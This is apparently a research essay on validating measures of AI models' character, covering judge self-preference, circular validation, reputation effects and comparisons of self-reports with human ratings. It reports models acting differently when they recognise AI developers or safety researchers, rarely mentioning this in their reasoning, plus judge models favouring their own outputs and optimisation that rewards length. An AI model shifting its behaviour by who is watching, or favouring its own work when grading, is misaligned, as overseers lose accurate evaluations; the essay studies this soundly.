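A model may also behave differently towards staff because of who they are. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues showed Claude the identities of 280 users, 70 from each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. They mainly used Claude Code, which shows the model the email address of anyone logged in with an Anthropic account. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. In one, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality.

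Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in these predictions with the well-known AI people than with the general public, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented employees had a smaller effect of the same kind. The differences were much larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5.0 percentage points less confident and 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 percentage points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

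The effect extends beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them expressed less confidence to her, 16 by a statistically significant margin. When they tested all 280 identities on another developer's model, GLM-5.2, people in AI safety again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell ranked only 45th. A correction for one person and one model would therefore not transfer to another.

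Models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main experiment, they did so in 0.84 per cent of the trials that the researchers checked, so a user would have little chance of noticing.

Anthropic's staff described Opus 4.7 as humble. A model that sounds less sure of itself when it recognises its developers might well give them that impression, but the average effects look too small to explain their description, and the study did not measure humility or warmth. The study does suggest that the people who know most about a model's intended character may see some of its least typical behaviour.

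### Interpreting a disagreement

When people's impressions contradict a score, a researcher can start by applying the measure to those people's own conversations. Suppose staff call a model warm although its published warmth score is low. If their own conversations score high, their impression is consistent with the measure, and the published score could still be right for the public. The staff are unrepresentative, perhaps because they brought the model unusual tasks, wrote in a different language, used a test version or were recognised by the model.

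If the staff's conversations also score low, the staff's impressions conflict with the scores for the same text. The measure may not cover what the staff noticed, just as OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy. This is more likely when people in different settings independently report the same specific behaviour and can point to examples. The researcher can then write a test for that behaviour and see whether the behaviour turns up in conversations that nobody has complained about.

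The staff's impressions and the measure may instead reflect different constructs, as may have happened when Anthropic's staff called Opus 4.6 brief. A researcher can check by showing people the individual labels. If they agree that a reply contained encouragement and positive framing but still would not call it warm, the labels are accurate and the score is misnamed.

The observers may also be mistaken. This is most plausible when the reported difference is small, when the trait is hard to see in a single conversation, or when the impression fits a common assumption about which traits go together. A complaint about Thai characters in an English answer has none of these weaknesses, and a company should act on it even if all its evaluations look normal.

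## When is the agreement circular?

Suppose a company successfully trains a model to be warm. Its researchers then give the model a high warmth score, and users call it warm. The company's training caused both results, but their agreement is not circular, because both depend on how the model behaves. If the training had failed, the score would have been low and users would not have found the replies warm.

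Now suppose the training fails, but the company has already announced a warm new model. Users who have read the announcement report warmth anyway. The researchers score replies with a second model, whose training data included the new model's reputation, and this leads it to rate borderline replies as warm. The score and the impressions match, although the replies are no warmer than before. This is circular validation, which means supporting a measure by its agreement with something else when both were influenced by the same source, other than the model's behaviour.

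To tell whether agreement is circular, a researcher can ask whether the match would have appeared even if the model had behaved differently. The Decoder objected that Anthropic's results match profiles that Anthropic itself had described. The objection succeeds only if Anthropic's expectations could have shaped both the profiles and the scores independently of the models' replies.

Psychologists have long worried about a similar fault in the validation of employment tests. An employer can check a test by comparing applicants' scores with the ratings that supervisors give them a year later. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate the high scorers well because they expect good work from them. The scores will then predict the ratings even if the test has nothing to do with the job. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, because something irrelevant has affected the standard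 for judging the test. The simplest remedy is to keep the scores from the supervisors until they have handed in their ratings.

Contamination can also arise from differences in opportunity. If an employer gives high scorers the best sales territories, they will sell more because of the territories. Similarly, if a company markets a model for personal conversations, people will talk to it more about subjects like grief and less about spreadsheets, so they will see more warmth. Anthropic adjusted its scores for task and topic, but users who describe their own experience make no such adjustment.

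In employment testing, the usual worry is that the test scores influence the ratings. With AI models, impressions can also influence the behavioural measure, and a launch post can influence both.

### Two ways to get the same correlation

Suppose that warmth scores and users' ratings for a set of models each depend on two things: how warm the replies are (behaviour) and what people publicly say about the models (reputation). A loading states how strongly the scores or ratings follow each of these, on the same scale as a correlation. If behaviour and reputation are independent, and the remaining errors in the scores and ratings are too, the correlation between scores and ratings is the sum of two products:

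*correlation = (scores' loading on behaviour × ratings' loading on behaviour) + (scores' loading on reputation × ratings' loading on reputation)*

| | Mostly reputation | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings on behaviour (scores, ratings) | .3 and .3 | .7 and .73 |
| Loadings on reputation (scores, ratings) | .6 and .7 | 0 and 0 |
| Agreement through behaviour | .09 | .51 |
| Agreement through reputation | .42 | 0 |
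| Correlation | .51 | .51 |

A researcher who knows only that the correlation is .51 can't tell which column describes the measure. If reputation stopped affecting the scores and ratings, the correlation would fall to .09 in the first case and stay at .51 in the second. Controlling for reputation statistically would also leave little agreement in the first case, with a correlation of about .16. This is higher than .09 because statistical control also removes the variation that reputation caused.

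Reputation inflates the agreement only if it affects both the scores and the ratings. If the scores had a loading of .6 on reputation but the ratings had none, the second product would be zero and the correlation would be .09. A biased judge is a serious fault in a measure, but it makes a match circular only if the same bias, or its source, also affects the impressions. With only three models, a bias that affects just one side can still produce a match by chance.

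In practice, reputations are usually at least partly deserved. If reputation and behaviour correlated at .5 in the first case, the correlation between scores and ratings would rise to about .7. The scores would also correlate at .6 with behaviour (.3 + .5 × .6), so they would rank well-known models fairly well. They would do much worse with new models that had no reputation and with models that had changed since people formed their opinions, which are the ones a developer most needs to measure.

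### Choices made with the answer in mind

Impressions can influence a measure before anyone uses it. Choosing to study warmth because users talk about it is harmless, since the measure can still rank the models differently from users' impressions. The risk is greater when impressions also decide what counts as warmth. Suppose a researcher thinks of Sonnet 4.6 as warm and puts several of its replies into the judge's instructions as examples. The judge may then reward any resemblance to Sonnet 4.6, including its layout and favourite words, and will probably rank it as the warmest model. The researcher could detect this by taking the examples from a model outside the comparison and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

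Anthropic's study avoids most of this problem because it used Huang and colleagues' older list of values, but the researchers still had to name the axes. They named one Warmth vs. Rigor, although efficiency is also among the strongest values at the Rigor end. If they had called it Warmth vs. Efficiency, Opus 4.7's reputation for rigour would not have obviously matched any axis. People who know nothing about the models could name the axes from the lists of values alone, which would show how much the models' reputations influenced the original names.

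Researchers can also revise a method until the results look right, even without intending to cheat. People are more likely to look for mistakes when a ranking is unexpected, so they may stop revising as soon as the supposedly warmest model comes first. In the earlier example with three models, an invalid method put the expected model first a third of the time. If the researchers tried up to five independent versions of it, at least one would do so 87 per cent of the time. A match would then raise confidence in the method from 50 to only 54 per cent. Real versions of a method resemble one another, so the chance of at least one match would be lower than 87 per cent.

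Anthropic had to decide how to group 3,307 values, which factors to adjust for and how many axes to keep. It does not say in its main article which of these decisions it made before seeing where the models fell. There is no sign that it made these choices to match informal impressions of the models, but a reader can't rule it out.

Researchers can reassure readers by reporting the results of the versions of the analysis they did not choose. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, where they measured how much model judges favour models from their own series, such as Llama. They ran 72 versions, varying how they handled ties, prompts and judge size. Every version found favouritism, from 3.9 to 23.1 percentage points. Their headline figure of 6.7 points was in the lowest quarter, so they had not picked the most striking result. A stricter check is to settle the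 method and then apply it to a model that nobody on the team has used.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge that rates its own family highly may be right, because its family may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers, because the comparison doesn't separate bias from differences in quality.

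Awuni and colleagues showed how misleading the simple comparison can be. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between pairs of answers, but never judged their own answers. The Qwen judge appeared to favour its family by 16 points, and the Yi judge appeared to have almost no bias. However, Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the apparent bias correlated at .95 with answer quality across the four families.

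The researchers then kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 per cent of the available points, with ties counting as half, while the other three judges gave them an average of 42.1 per cent. Answer quality can't explain this 7.6-point difference. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, the judge assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in same-family answers as in other answers. When the researchers adjusted for this, the link between family and preference shrank by 61 per cent, although they warn that this does not prove familiarity was the cause.

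The models in that study are fairly old, but newer ones behave similarly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

*self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it*

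A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models had positive results, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closest to expert opinion.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) covers the task most like Anthropic's labelling, in which judges decided whether a reply met a criterion. Among replies that failed a criterion, the researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed its own replies and how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. They divided the first rate by the second, so a ratio above 1 is a sign of self-preference. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, GPT-5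 had a ratio of 20, although it made few mistakes overall.

Claude's results in these two studies depend heavily on the task:

| Judge | Task | Treatment of its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Ranking medical answers | 0.97 places higher than other judges ranked it |
| Opus 5 | Scoring the same answers from 0 to 5 | 0.02 points higher |
| Sonnet 5 | Ranking medical answers | 0.65 places higher |
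| Sonnet 5 | Scoring the same answers from 0 to 5 | 0.09 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes-or-no criteria, programming | Wrongly passed failures 1.78 times as often |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes-or-no criteria, medical conversations | Wrongly passed failures 0.93 times as often |

Marking a value as present or absent is more like scoring or answering yes or no than like ranking, so the rankings probably overstate the danger for Anthropic's study. But the reassuring result for medical conversations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had no correct answers for those criteria and used the majority vote of five judges, including Sonnet 4.5. They also found that judges in general favoured themselves more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, and communication is closer to warmth than accuracy is.

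Other studies found mixed evidence of self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge penalised its own by 2.8. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when judges from two families marked answers against a detailed rubric, but it tested only one model from each. Researchers should test each new judge for this bias because it is common and its size and direction vary.

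Self-preference alone probably doesn't explain the match on Sonnet 4.6's warmth. All three models in Anthropic's study are Claude models, so a preference for the family should affect them about equally and mostly cancel out. Ansari and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the self-preference that would remain. Judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Together with the figure of 1.22, this implies that a judge raised its own answers by about 1.4 places and its sibling model's by about 1.2. The researchers caution that two models per family are too few to separate self-preference from family preference properly.

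If Sonnet 4.6, which did the labelling, favoured itself in general, it would have found more accuracy and rigour in its own replies, as well as more warmth. But it rated itself the least rigorous of the three models, so any bias towards itself would have to be specific to warmth.

A more serious possibility is that Anthropic's staff and a Claude judge share an idea of warmth. Anthropic trains its models towards a particular character, and its staff know what that character is meant to be. Both might therefore call a reply warm when outsiders find it ingratiating. Unlike simple self-preference, a shared idea of warmth affects both the scores and the impressions.

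In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models followed their developer's published rules for behaviour, and deliberately used a model from the same developer as the judge. They regarded this as a minimum standard, which makes sense because failing would reveal a problem even though passing may show only that the company is consistent. Anthropic's model followed the rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. Averaging should have removed two-thirds of any favouritism, since each company's own judge made up only a third of the average.

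Changing the judge does not help if every judge uses the same flawed definition. One of OpenAI's rules required models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. Judges marked down replies that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR can save a life. Judges from different companies can agree because they all apply the same rule too literally. A researcher who suspects that a shared definition explains the agreement has to change the definition as well as the judge. For instance, the researcher could ask outsiders to describe warmth in their own words and give that description to another company's model.

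Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### When reputation reaches users and judges

People learn what to look for from launch posts and published profiles. Someone who has read that a model is warm may remember its jokes and overlook its curt replies, much as people in King and Koehler's handwriting experiment tended to see the links they expected.

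If the measure is sound, counting repeated impressions as separate evidence is double counting rather than circularity. Suppose a launch post describes a model as warm and ten reviewers repeat the description. The score will agree with all eleven if the post is right and with none if it is wrong, so the reviewers add no evidence beyond the post.

The wording of users' comments can reveal that they copied a developer's description. Anthropic's launch post for Sonnet 4.6 called the model "prosocial", a word few people would use for a chatbot unprompted. If reviewers then used the word, they probably got it from the post. Comments made before a description appeared, or about habits it did not mention, are better evidence.

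The agreement becomes circular if the judge also knows the model's reputation and recognises the model from its name or style. Experiments show that names affect judges, though not always in the expected direction. When Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their study with the names visible, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Most of the bias was present without names, so hiding them would not have removed it. *UDA* (2025) reports that real names reduce self-preference in large models but increase it in smaller ones.

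These experiments concern how a judge rates its own work, and a reputation for warmth could have a different effect. A researcher could test for this effect by showing a judge the same reply twice, once under Sonnet 4.6's name and once under Opus 4.7's. If the judge rates the reply as warm only under Sonnet 4.6's name, the rating reflects that model's reputation.

### Models that repeat what people say about them

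A model can also learn what people say about it and repeat this when asked to describe itself. If a researcher then compares its questionnaire answers with people's impressions, the same opinions appear on both sides of the comparison. Anthropic's July study labelled conversations and used no questionnaire, so this kind of repetition could not have produced its scores directly.

Most text about a model appears after its release, too late to be used in its own training. A new Claude model is therefore more likely to have been trained on text about earlier Claude models than about itself. If the new model differs from its predecessor on some trait but its self-description matches the predecessor, that description probably comes from text about earlier models.

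Anthropic has deliberately shown a model what people say about it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes an experimental section called "Impressions". Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public, so most people could not form their own impressions. For one part of the section, the company gave the model access to staff discussions about it on the messaging service Slack, then asked it to describe its own behaviour. Separate copies of the model gave consistent answers. According to Anthropic's summary, the model behaves like a collaborator, stands its ground when people disagree with it, and writes densely for readers who may not share its context.

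These answers can't confirm the staff's impressions, because the model had read those impressions just before answering. The consistency between copies is also weak evidence, just as it would be if several people described a film in similar terms after reading the same review.

In the system card, Anthropic asks readers to treat the section's observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against its formal evaluations, and warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories about itself. About three months later, in its study of Claude's values, the company did use impressions as evidence for a formal measure. This is compatible with the earlier caution, because the later study did not rely on a model's summary of staff opinion. But the caution would have suited that study too, since some of its impressions also came from staff.

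Some of what Mythos Preview wrote may have come from knowledge of its own habits. A researcher could find out how much by asking copies that had not seen the discussions to describe themselves. Other copies could read the discussions with two models' names swapped. If their self-descriptions followed the swapped text, they would have come from the text.

Anthropic also asked models whether they endorsed the constitution, its written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Mythos Preview endorsed it in all 25 answers, and each time noted that it was judging a document it had been trained on. In one comment it wrote, "I'm using spec-shaped values to judge the spec." Opus 4.6 raised this problem in 13 of 25 answers. The observation is correct, but it doesn't make the endorsement any more independent, and training may have produced the observation too.

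### Training towards the measure

Anthropic suggests using value profiles to check models before release and to monitor them afterwards. A developer who does this can optimise for a measure without meaning to, even without training on the scores, by keeping the versions that score well. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest warmth score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores correlate at .5 with actual warmth, the released version's actual warmth will on average be only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

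The rest of the high score comes from luck and from whatever else the judge rewards, possibly length. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after they adjusted for which model wrote it. A developer who kept selecting for such a judge's approval might get longer replies instead of better ones.

This kind of selection makes the agreement circular if the developer announces the high score and users then repeat it. The agreement is also circular if a developer trains a model on users' approval, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, and then cites users' approval as evidence that its measure of good behaviour works. To detect this, a developer can keep a second measure of warmth out of training and selection. If the first score rises from version to version while the second stays flat, the model has probably learned to produce whatever the first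 judge scores highly.

### After the profile is public

Anthropic's profiles of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have been public since July 2026. Anyone describing these models since then may have read that Sonnet 4.6 is warm and Opus 4.7 cautious, so their agreement with the profiles is weaker evidence than agreement from the remarks Anthropic collected beforehand. Descriptions of Mythos Preview's character became public before most people could use the model. If it becomes more widely available, many new users will already have read that it is opinionated and writes densely.

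Models also change faster than their reputations. By September 2026, Ansari and colleagues were already testing Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, whose names may lead people to expect them to behave like earlier Opus and Sonnet models. A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as Anthropic did when it briefly told Claude Code to keep its final replies short.

A change in behaviour between model versions helps researchers separate behaviour from reputation. If a new Sonnet model were noticeably less warm than the last one, a warmth score that depends on behaviour should fall immediately, but one that depends on reputation should stay high until people start to describe the model differently. Researchers could test users' ratings the same way if someone recorded them in the first days after the release.

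## What have systematic comparisons with human ratings found?

In several studies from 2026, people rated or labelled models' replies under a fixed procedure, so researchers could measure the agreement, which they can't do when an informal remark matches a model's profile. People and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but much less well about which were deferential. The models' descriptions of themselves mostly bore little relation to what people saw.

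### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras designed his questionnaire to find out why personality tests made for people predict models' behaviour badly. The tests may fail because models describe themselves inaccurately, or only because traits such as extraversion are a poor way to describe how models differ. If a questionnaire about models' own habits also failed, the human traits could not be the reason.

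The study tested 25 models from 17 developers on twelve candidate dimensions, including hedging, readiness to refuse, apologising, and warmth and rapport. Each dimension had 20 statements, which the models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and five scenarios with four possible responses each, for 300 items in total.

Contreras then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models. He searched for these groups in the first 15 administrations and used the other 15 to check them. Of the 240 statements, 100 fell clearly into five groups:

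| Factor | What a model with a high score claims | Statements | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | It adapts to users, structures its answers and engages | 29 | .972 |
| Deference | It stays within the request and withholds judgement | 26 | .974 |
| Guardedness | It is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | .936 |
| Boldness | It is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .930 |
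| Verbosity | It adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 19 | .940 |

The models' scores in the two sets of administrations correlated at .965 or higher on every factor. The factors were also nearly the same in both sets, though they depended somewhat on which developers' models the analysis included. Without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably.

Warmth did not form a factor of its own. Responsiveness, which Contreras describes as a broad "good assistant" factor, drew on 11 of the 12 candidate dimensions. Models whose self-reports score high on building rapport also tend to score high on organising answers well, so the questionnaire can't separate the two.

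To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave each of them 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each request. People rated 300 of the 2,500 replies on all five factors, judging individual replies rather than a model as a whole. Contreras averaged their ratings to get a score for each model, usually from about 37 ratings of 7 to 19 replies. He also had three models rate the full set of replies, except those from their own developers' models. These judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

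The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Self-reports and people | Self-reports and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .53 (.32 to .72) | .59 (.06 to .86) |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .14 (−.30 to .50) | .25 (−.21 to .59) |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.11 (−.43 to .12) | .63 (.18 to .84) |
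| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | −.11 (−.45 to .26) | .55 (.25 to .77) |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .20 (−.12 to .49) | .53 (.11 to .82) |
| Average | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .13 (.02 to .23) | .51 (.28 to .66) |

The last column matters most for studies like Anthropic's, which use a model judge to score what models write. People and judges clearly agreed on every factor except deference, but the intervals are so wide that agreement on responsiveness could be negligible, very strong or anywhere in between.

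Noise in the human ratings lowers every correlation with them. Contreras estimated how much by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing the halves. The reliability of the ratings ranged from .31 for deference and verbosity to .62 for guardedness, so even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated with them at only .55 to .78, depending on the factor. Correcting for noise raises the correlation for self-reported verbosity from .40 to .71, although the uncertainty remains large. The other four correlations stay between −.18 and .26, so noise does not explain why they are low.

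The same correction casts doubt on Contreras's view that judges rely on length much more than people do. Contreras bases this view on the correlation between word count and verbosity ratings, which is .87 for judges and .44 for people. Dividing .44 by the square root of the human ratings' reliability (√.31, or about .56) gives about .79, so people may rely on length nearly as much as judges do. This estimate is rough, because the interval around .44 runs from .08 to .73.

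His finding on guardedness is also somewhat tentative, because only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out caution or the lack of it. On those four, self-reports and people's ratings correlated at .35 (interval −.05 to .62), compared with −.14 overall. Each model had only six to nine ratings on these requests, so the higher figure may be due to chance, but models may also describe their caution somewhat better than the overall result suggests.

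Models' self-descriptions also depended on the type of question. Contreras ranked the models on the same dimensions using statements and scenarios, and found that the two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. A model that scored as cautious on the statements was no more likely than others to choose the cautious response in a scenario.

A mistake in an earlier version of the study shows that high reliability does not guarantee valid results. Every factor includes some reversed statements, whose ratings must be flipped before averaging. Contreras flipped them when he calculated reliability but not when he compared the scores with behaviour. The reliability figures therefore looked excellent, while the guardedness scores in the comparison correlated at −.42 with the correct ones. He had reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when he fixed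 the mistake.

### Self-reports that agree with judges but not with people

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at .59 with each other. Contreras tested whether a single shared attribute could explain all three correlations.

Suppose that it could, and that nothing else connects the three measures. Self-reports, judges and people then have loadings *s*, *j* and *p* on that attribute, each between 0 and 1, and every correlation is the product of two loadings:

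*self-reports and judges: s × j = .53*

*judges and people: j × p = .59*

*self-reports and people: s × p*

Multiplying the first two correlations gives s × p × j². Since j can't be more than 1, s × p must be at least as large as this product. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31 (Contreras gets .32 from unrounded figures), but it was .18.

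Contreras suggests that training may give language models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which could explain why self-reports match judges' ratings better than people's. A model would describe itself by that standard and a judge would reward replies that met it, while people might care about other things. Length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the link between self-reports and judges' ratings, because it became stronger (.67) when he controlled for them. Simple self-preference is also an unlikely explanation, since no judge rated its own developer's models.

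But the evidence is weak. The interval for the shortfall of .14 runs from a shortfall of .36 to an excess of .07, so chance could have produced it. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gave a p-value of .042, just under the usual .05 threshold, and Contreras acknowledges that the difference would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. His earlier version firmly rejected the single-attribute explanation, but only because of the scoring mistake.

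Even so, a researcher with only the questionnaire and the judges would have found a correlation of .53 and might have presented it as convergent evidence. The human ratings make that conclusion doubtful. Anthropic's comparison at least included people's remarks, however informal.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have dismissed self-reports too quickly. Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict their actions much better, with a correlation of about .47. How well a model's self-reports predict its actions also depends on whether it answers the questions in the same conversation in which it later acts.

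One study tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game involving risk, and tests of sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty (based on how confident the model says it is) and implicit bias. Before each task, the model answered questions about that specific behaviour. Before the card game, for example, it was asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully, whereas a general questionnaire would ask whether it was a cautious person. Nobody told the models to act consistently with their answers.

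When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for the card game. General personality traits barely predicted behaviour on these tasks, with correlations of .07 at most.

The correlation for implicit bias was −.59, so the models gave more stereotyped responses when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this result as support for their theory. They had expected a negative correlation because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A company that believed the models' stated intentions would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about how stereotyped their responses were.

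When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between a model's answers and its behaviour collapsed for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias and honesty. The results probably changed because a model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation, and they influence what it does next. In that case, the questionnaire partly causes the behaviour it seems to predict. Ordinary users do not begin conversations with a questionnaire, so the result from separate conversations is the better guide to normal use.

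These correlations also differ from a behavioural profile because Kocielnik and colleagues calculated them within each model, across about 54 runs of each task with different settings and instructions. The correlation of .67 means that a model usually behaved more honestly in the runs in which it expressed more support for honesty. It doesn't mean that a model that claims to be more honest than its rivals really is. The average correlation across the tasks also varied between models from the same developer. It was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

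The two studies are compatible. Contreras asked about general habits, began a new conversation for every question and compared models with one another, but Kocielnik and colleagues found good predictions mainly under the opposite conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the models' answers with their behaviour in the tasks, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed that behaviour.

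### Reliable profiles that change with the setting

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) measured behaviour with 3,200 scenarios covering 20 tendencies, such as organisation, modesty and willingness to take financial risks. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. In the four settings, the model chose for itself, advised a user on everyday life, advised a user on a task, or carried out the task. A model's score for organisation, for example, was the percentage of scenarios in which it took the more organised course.

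Taubenfeld and colleagues then compared the models' scores in the scenarios with their answers to questionnaires about the same tendencies. The average gap was 22.7 percentage points, and a fifth of the comparisons had a gap of at least 40 points. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models often rated themselves as doing more than they did in the scenarios. For general impulsiveness, however, most models gave more impulsive advice than their self-ratings implied. Self-reports therefore cannot be corrected by assuming that models always rate themselves too favourably.

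A questionnaire can rank models correctly even when its scores are many percentage points away from the models' measured behaviour. Suppose three models choose the organised option in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of scenarios, and score 63, 73 and 83 out of 100 on the questionnaire. The gap is 23 points for each model, but both methods put them in the same order. A questionnaire score measures strength of agreement, so there is no reason to expect it to equal a frequency. The evidence on rankings comes from Contreras and from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who both found that self-reports often put models in the wrong order.

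The behavioural profiles were very reliable. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios within a setting into two halves, the two versions of a model's profile correlated at .933 on average. This correlation is calculated across the 20 scores of a single model. If all the models were more responsible than reckless, their profiles would have a similar shape, and the correlation could be high even if the test barely distinguished between models.

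Changing the setting made a much bigger difference than changing the scenarios. Profiles of the same model in different settings correlated at .76 on average, with individual models ranging from .37 to .97. The two kinds of advice gave similar profiles (.89), but the profiles from choosing for itself and from tasks were less alike (.63). If the differences were only noise, these correlations would all be above .9. The models did behave differently across settings, so a profile based on advice may poorly describe how a model carries out tasks. Two users who ask for different kinds of help could therefore form opposite but accurate impressions of the same model.

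A model's answers can be reliable enough to identify it without showing what it is like. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. The answers were so consistent that the researchers could tell which model had produced them, partly because the models differed in how often they gave no valid answer. This ranged from 1.9 per cent of items for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

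### What people judged in three scenario studies

Researchers often report that they validated a measure with human raters, but the raters may have judged something other than the models' character.

Taubenfeld and colleagues, a team led from Google Research, used people at two main stages. Three annotators first checked every scenario, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that it was a real dilemma and that one action clearly showed the trait being tested and the other its opposite. This left 2,357 dilemmas about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 then chose the better action. None of them rated a model or read its replies.

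In one dilemma, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit it. Nine in ten people preferred to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. The measure may still have recorded the model's advice perfectly, even though people disagreed with that advice. Similarly, even some of the best models opposed a clear majority in 15 to 20 per cent of cases, which is a finding about the models, not an error rate for the test. The annotators' check of whether the dilemmas test the right traits is better evidence of validity. The researchers also checked the judge's accuracy by reviewing 100 labels, and found no mistakes.

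In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving well has some downside, such as maintaining a criticism when the user claims to be an expert. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. To check its scores, they had 50 people score 50 of the conversations in the same way, with five people scoring each one. (Both researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the raters.) The average human score correlated at .84 with Claude's, and the two were within one point of each other in 84 per cent of the conversations.

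This is good evidence that the judge scored conversations much as people would, but it does not validate the ranking of the models. Spread evenly over 24 models, 50 conversations would be about two for each. High agreement on single replies can also hide a reversed ranking, as in this invented example about caution:

| Request | Model A, people | Model A, judge | Model B, people | Model B, judge |
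|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Recipe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Across the four replies, human and judge ratings correlate at .80, because both rate the medical replies as much more cautious than the recipes. Yet people rate model A as more cautious than model B, while the judge does the reverse. The differences between requests are large enough to hide a consistent bias in how the judge rates the two models. To detect it, a researcher would need enough human ratings of each model to compare the averages.

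People and the judge also gave different reasons for similar scores. Both marked which desirable and undesirable behaviours they had seen in each conversation. Petrova and Burden measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 when the judge finds exactly what most people found and 0 when nothing overlaps. The score was .69 for desirable behaviours and only .11 for undesirable ones. They suggest that unclear definitions or the layout of the survey may be partly responsible. Agreement on overall scores is therefore not evidence that the judge and people agree on why a model scored badly.

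The disagreement about reasons makes another of their results harder to interpret. The 37 behaviours they tested correlated with one another at .54 on average across models, and a single factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a general tendency to behave well, but it could partly be a halo effect in the judge's scores. The factor also correlated at .72 with an index of the models' general capabilities. If people scored enough conversations to give an average for each model and behaviour, researchers could check whether the factor was just as strong in the human scores.

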